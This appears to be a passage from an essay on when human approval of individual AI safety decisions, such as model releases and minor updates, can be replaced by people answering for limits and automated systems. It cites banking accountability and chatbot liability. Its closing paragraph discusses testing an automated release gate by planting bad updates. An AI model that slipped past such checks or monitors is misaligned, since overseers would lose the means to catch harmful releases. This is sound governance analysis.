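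Britain's rules for bankers show how people can be held responsible for a system without approving each thing it does. Senior managers answer for their areas of a bank, and regulators can punish one who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later, a regulator within the Bank of England fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed its supplier properly. He had to answer for how the bank had prepared the system, though nobody had expected him to approve individual payments.

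Individual approval is easiest to replace in this way when there are many similar cases, mistakes soon show up, and someone can undo them. AI safety decisions vary a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

Human approval of each case is easiest to drop for policy choices that depend on value judgments. Once people have decided how many harmless requests a filter may block to prevent one attack, nobody needs to approve each blocked request. People would still set the limit, revise it and settle the cases it doesn't cover.

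The requirement that a human make judgments that carry liability could be dropped where the possible harm is small enough to compensate. A company can let AI decide and pay for its mistakes, as Air Canada had to when its chatbot made one. An auditor could take responsibility for the method AI uses to check a developer's records without approving every check. Where the law allows only a licensed person to issue a certificate, legislators would have to change the law before AI could issue it.

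Whether public rulings could be left to software depends heavily on how precise the rule being applied is. An agency could let software reject any model that scored above a published threshold, provided that the developer could appeal to an official. Engin and colleagues would probably object because blocking a product uses coercive power, but their objection is more convincing when the agency must weigh a model's dangers against its benefits.

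The case for dropping individual approval is weakest for the release of a significantly more capable model. At 12 releases a year, a developer would need almost 42 years to reach Utah's 500th case, and by then results from the early models would be weak evidence about the latest ones. After one year without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 22 percent. Some failures would also be irreversible, particularly if the developer had published the model's weights. If the officer uses his 10 hours a month to check for mistakes, the extra chance of catching one is worth the time.

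Minor updates are more like acne prescriptions. An officer could set limits in advance, for example that an update must not raise any dangerous-capability score or weaken a safeguard, and let AI release the updates that stay within them. He would answer for the limits and for the system that applied them. To do that responsibly, he would need to know how often the system let a bad update through. Someone could measure this by planting bad updates, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. He would also need the power to suspend automatic releases when the results got worse.
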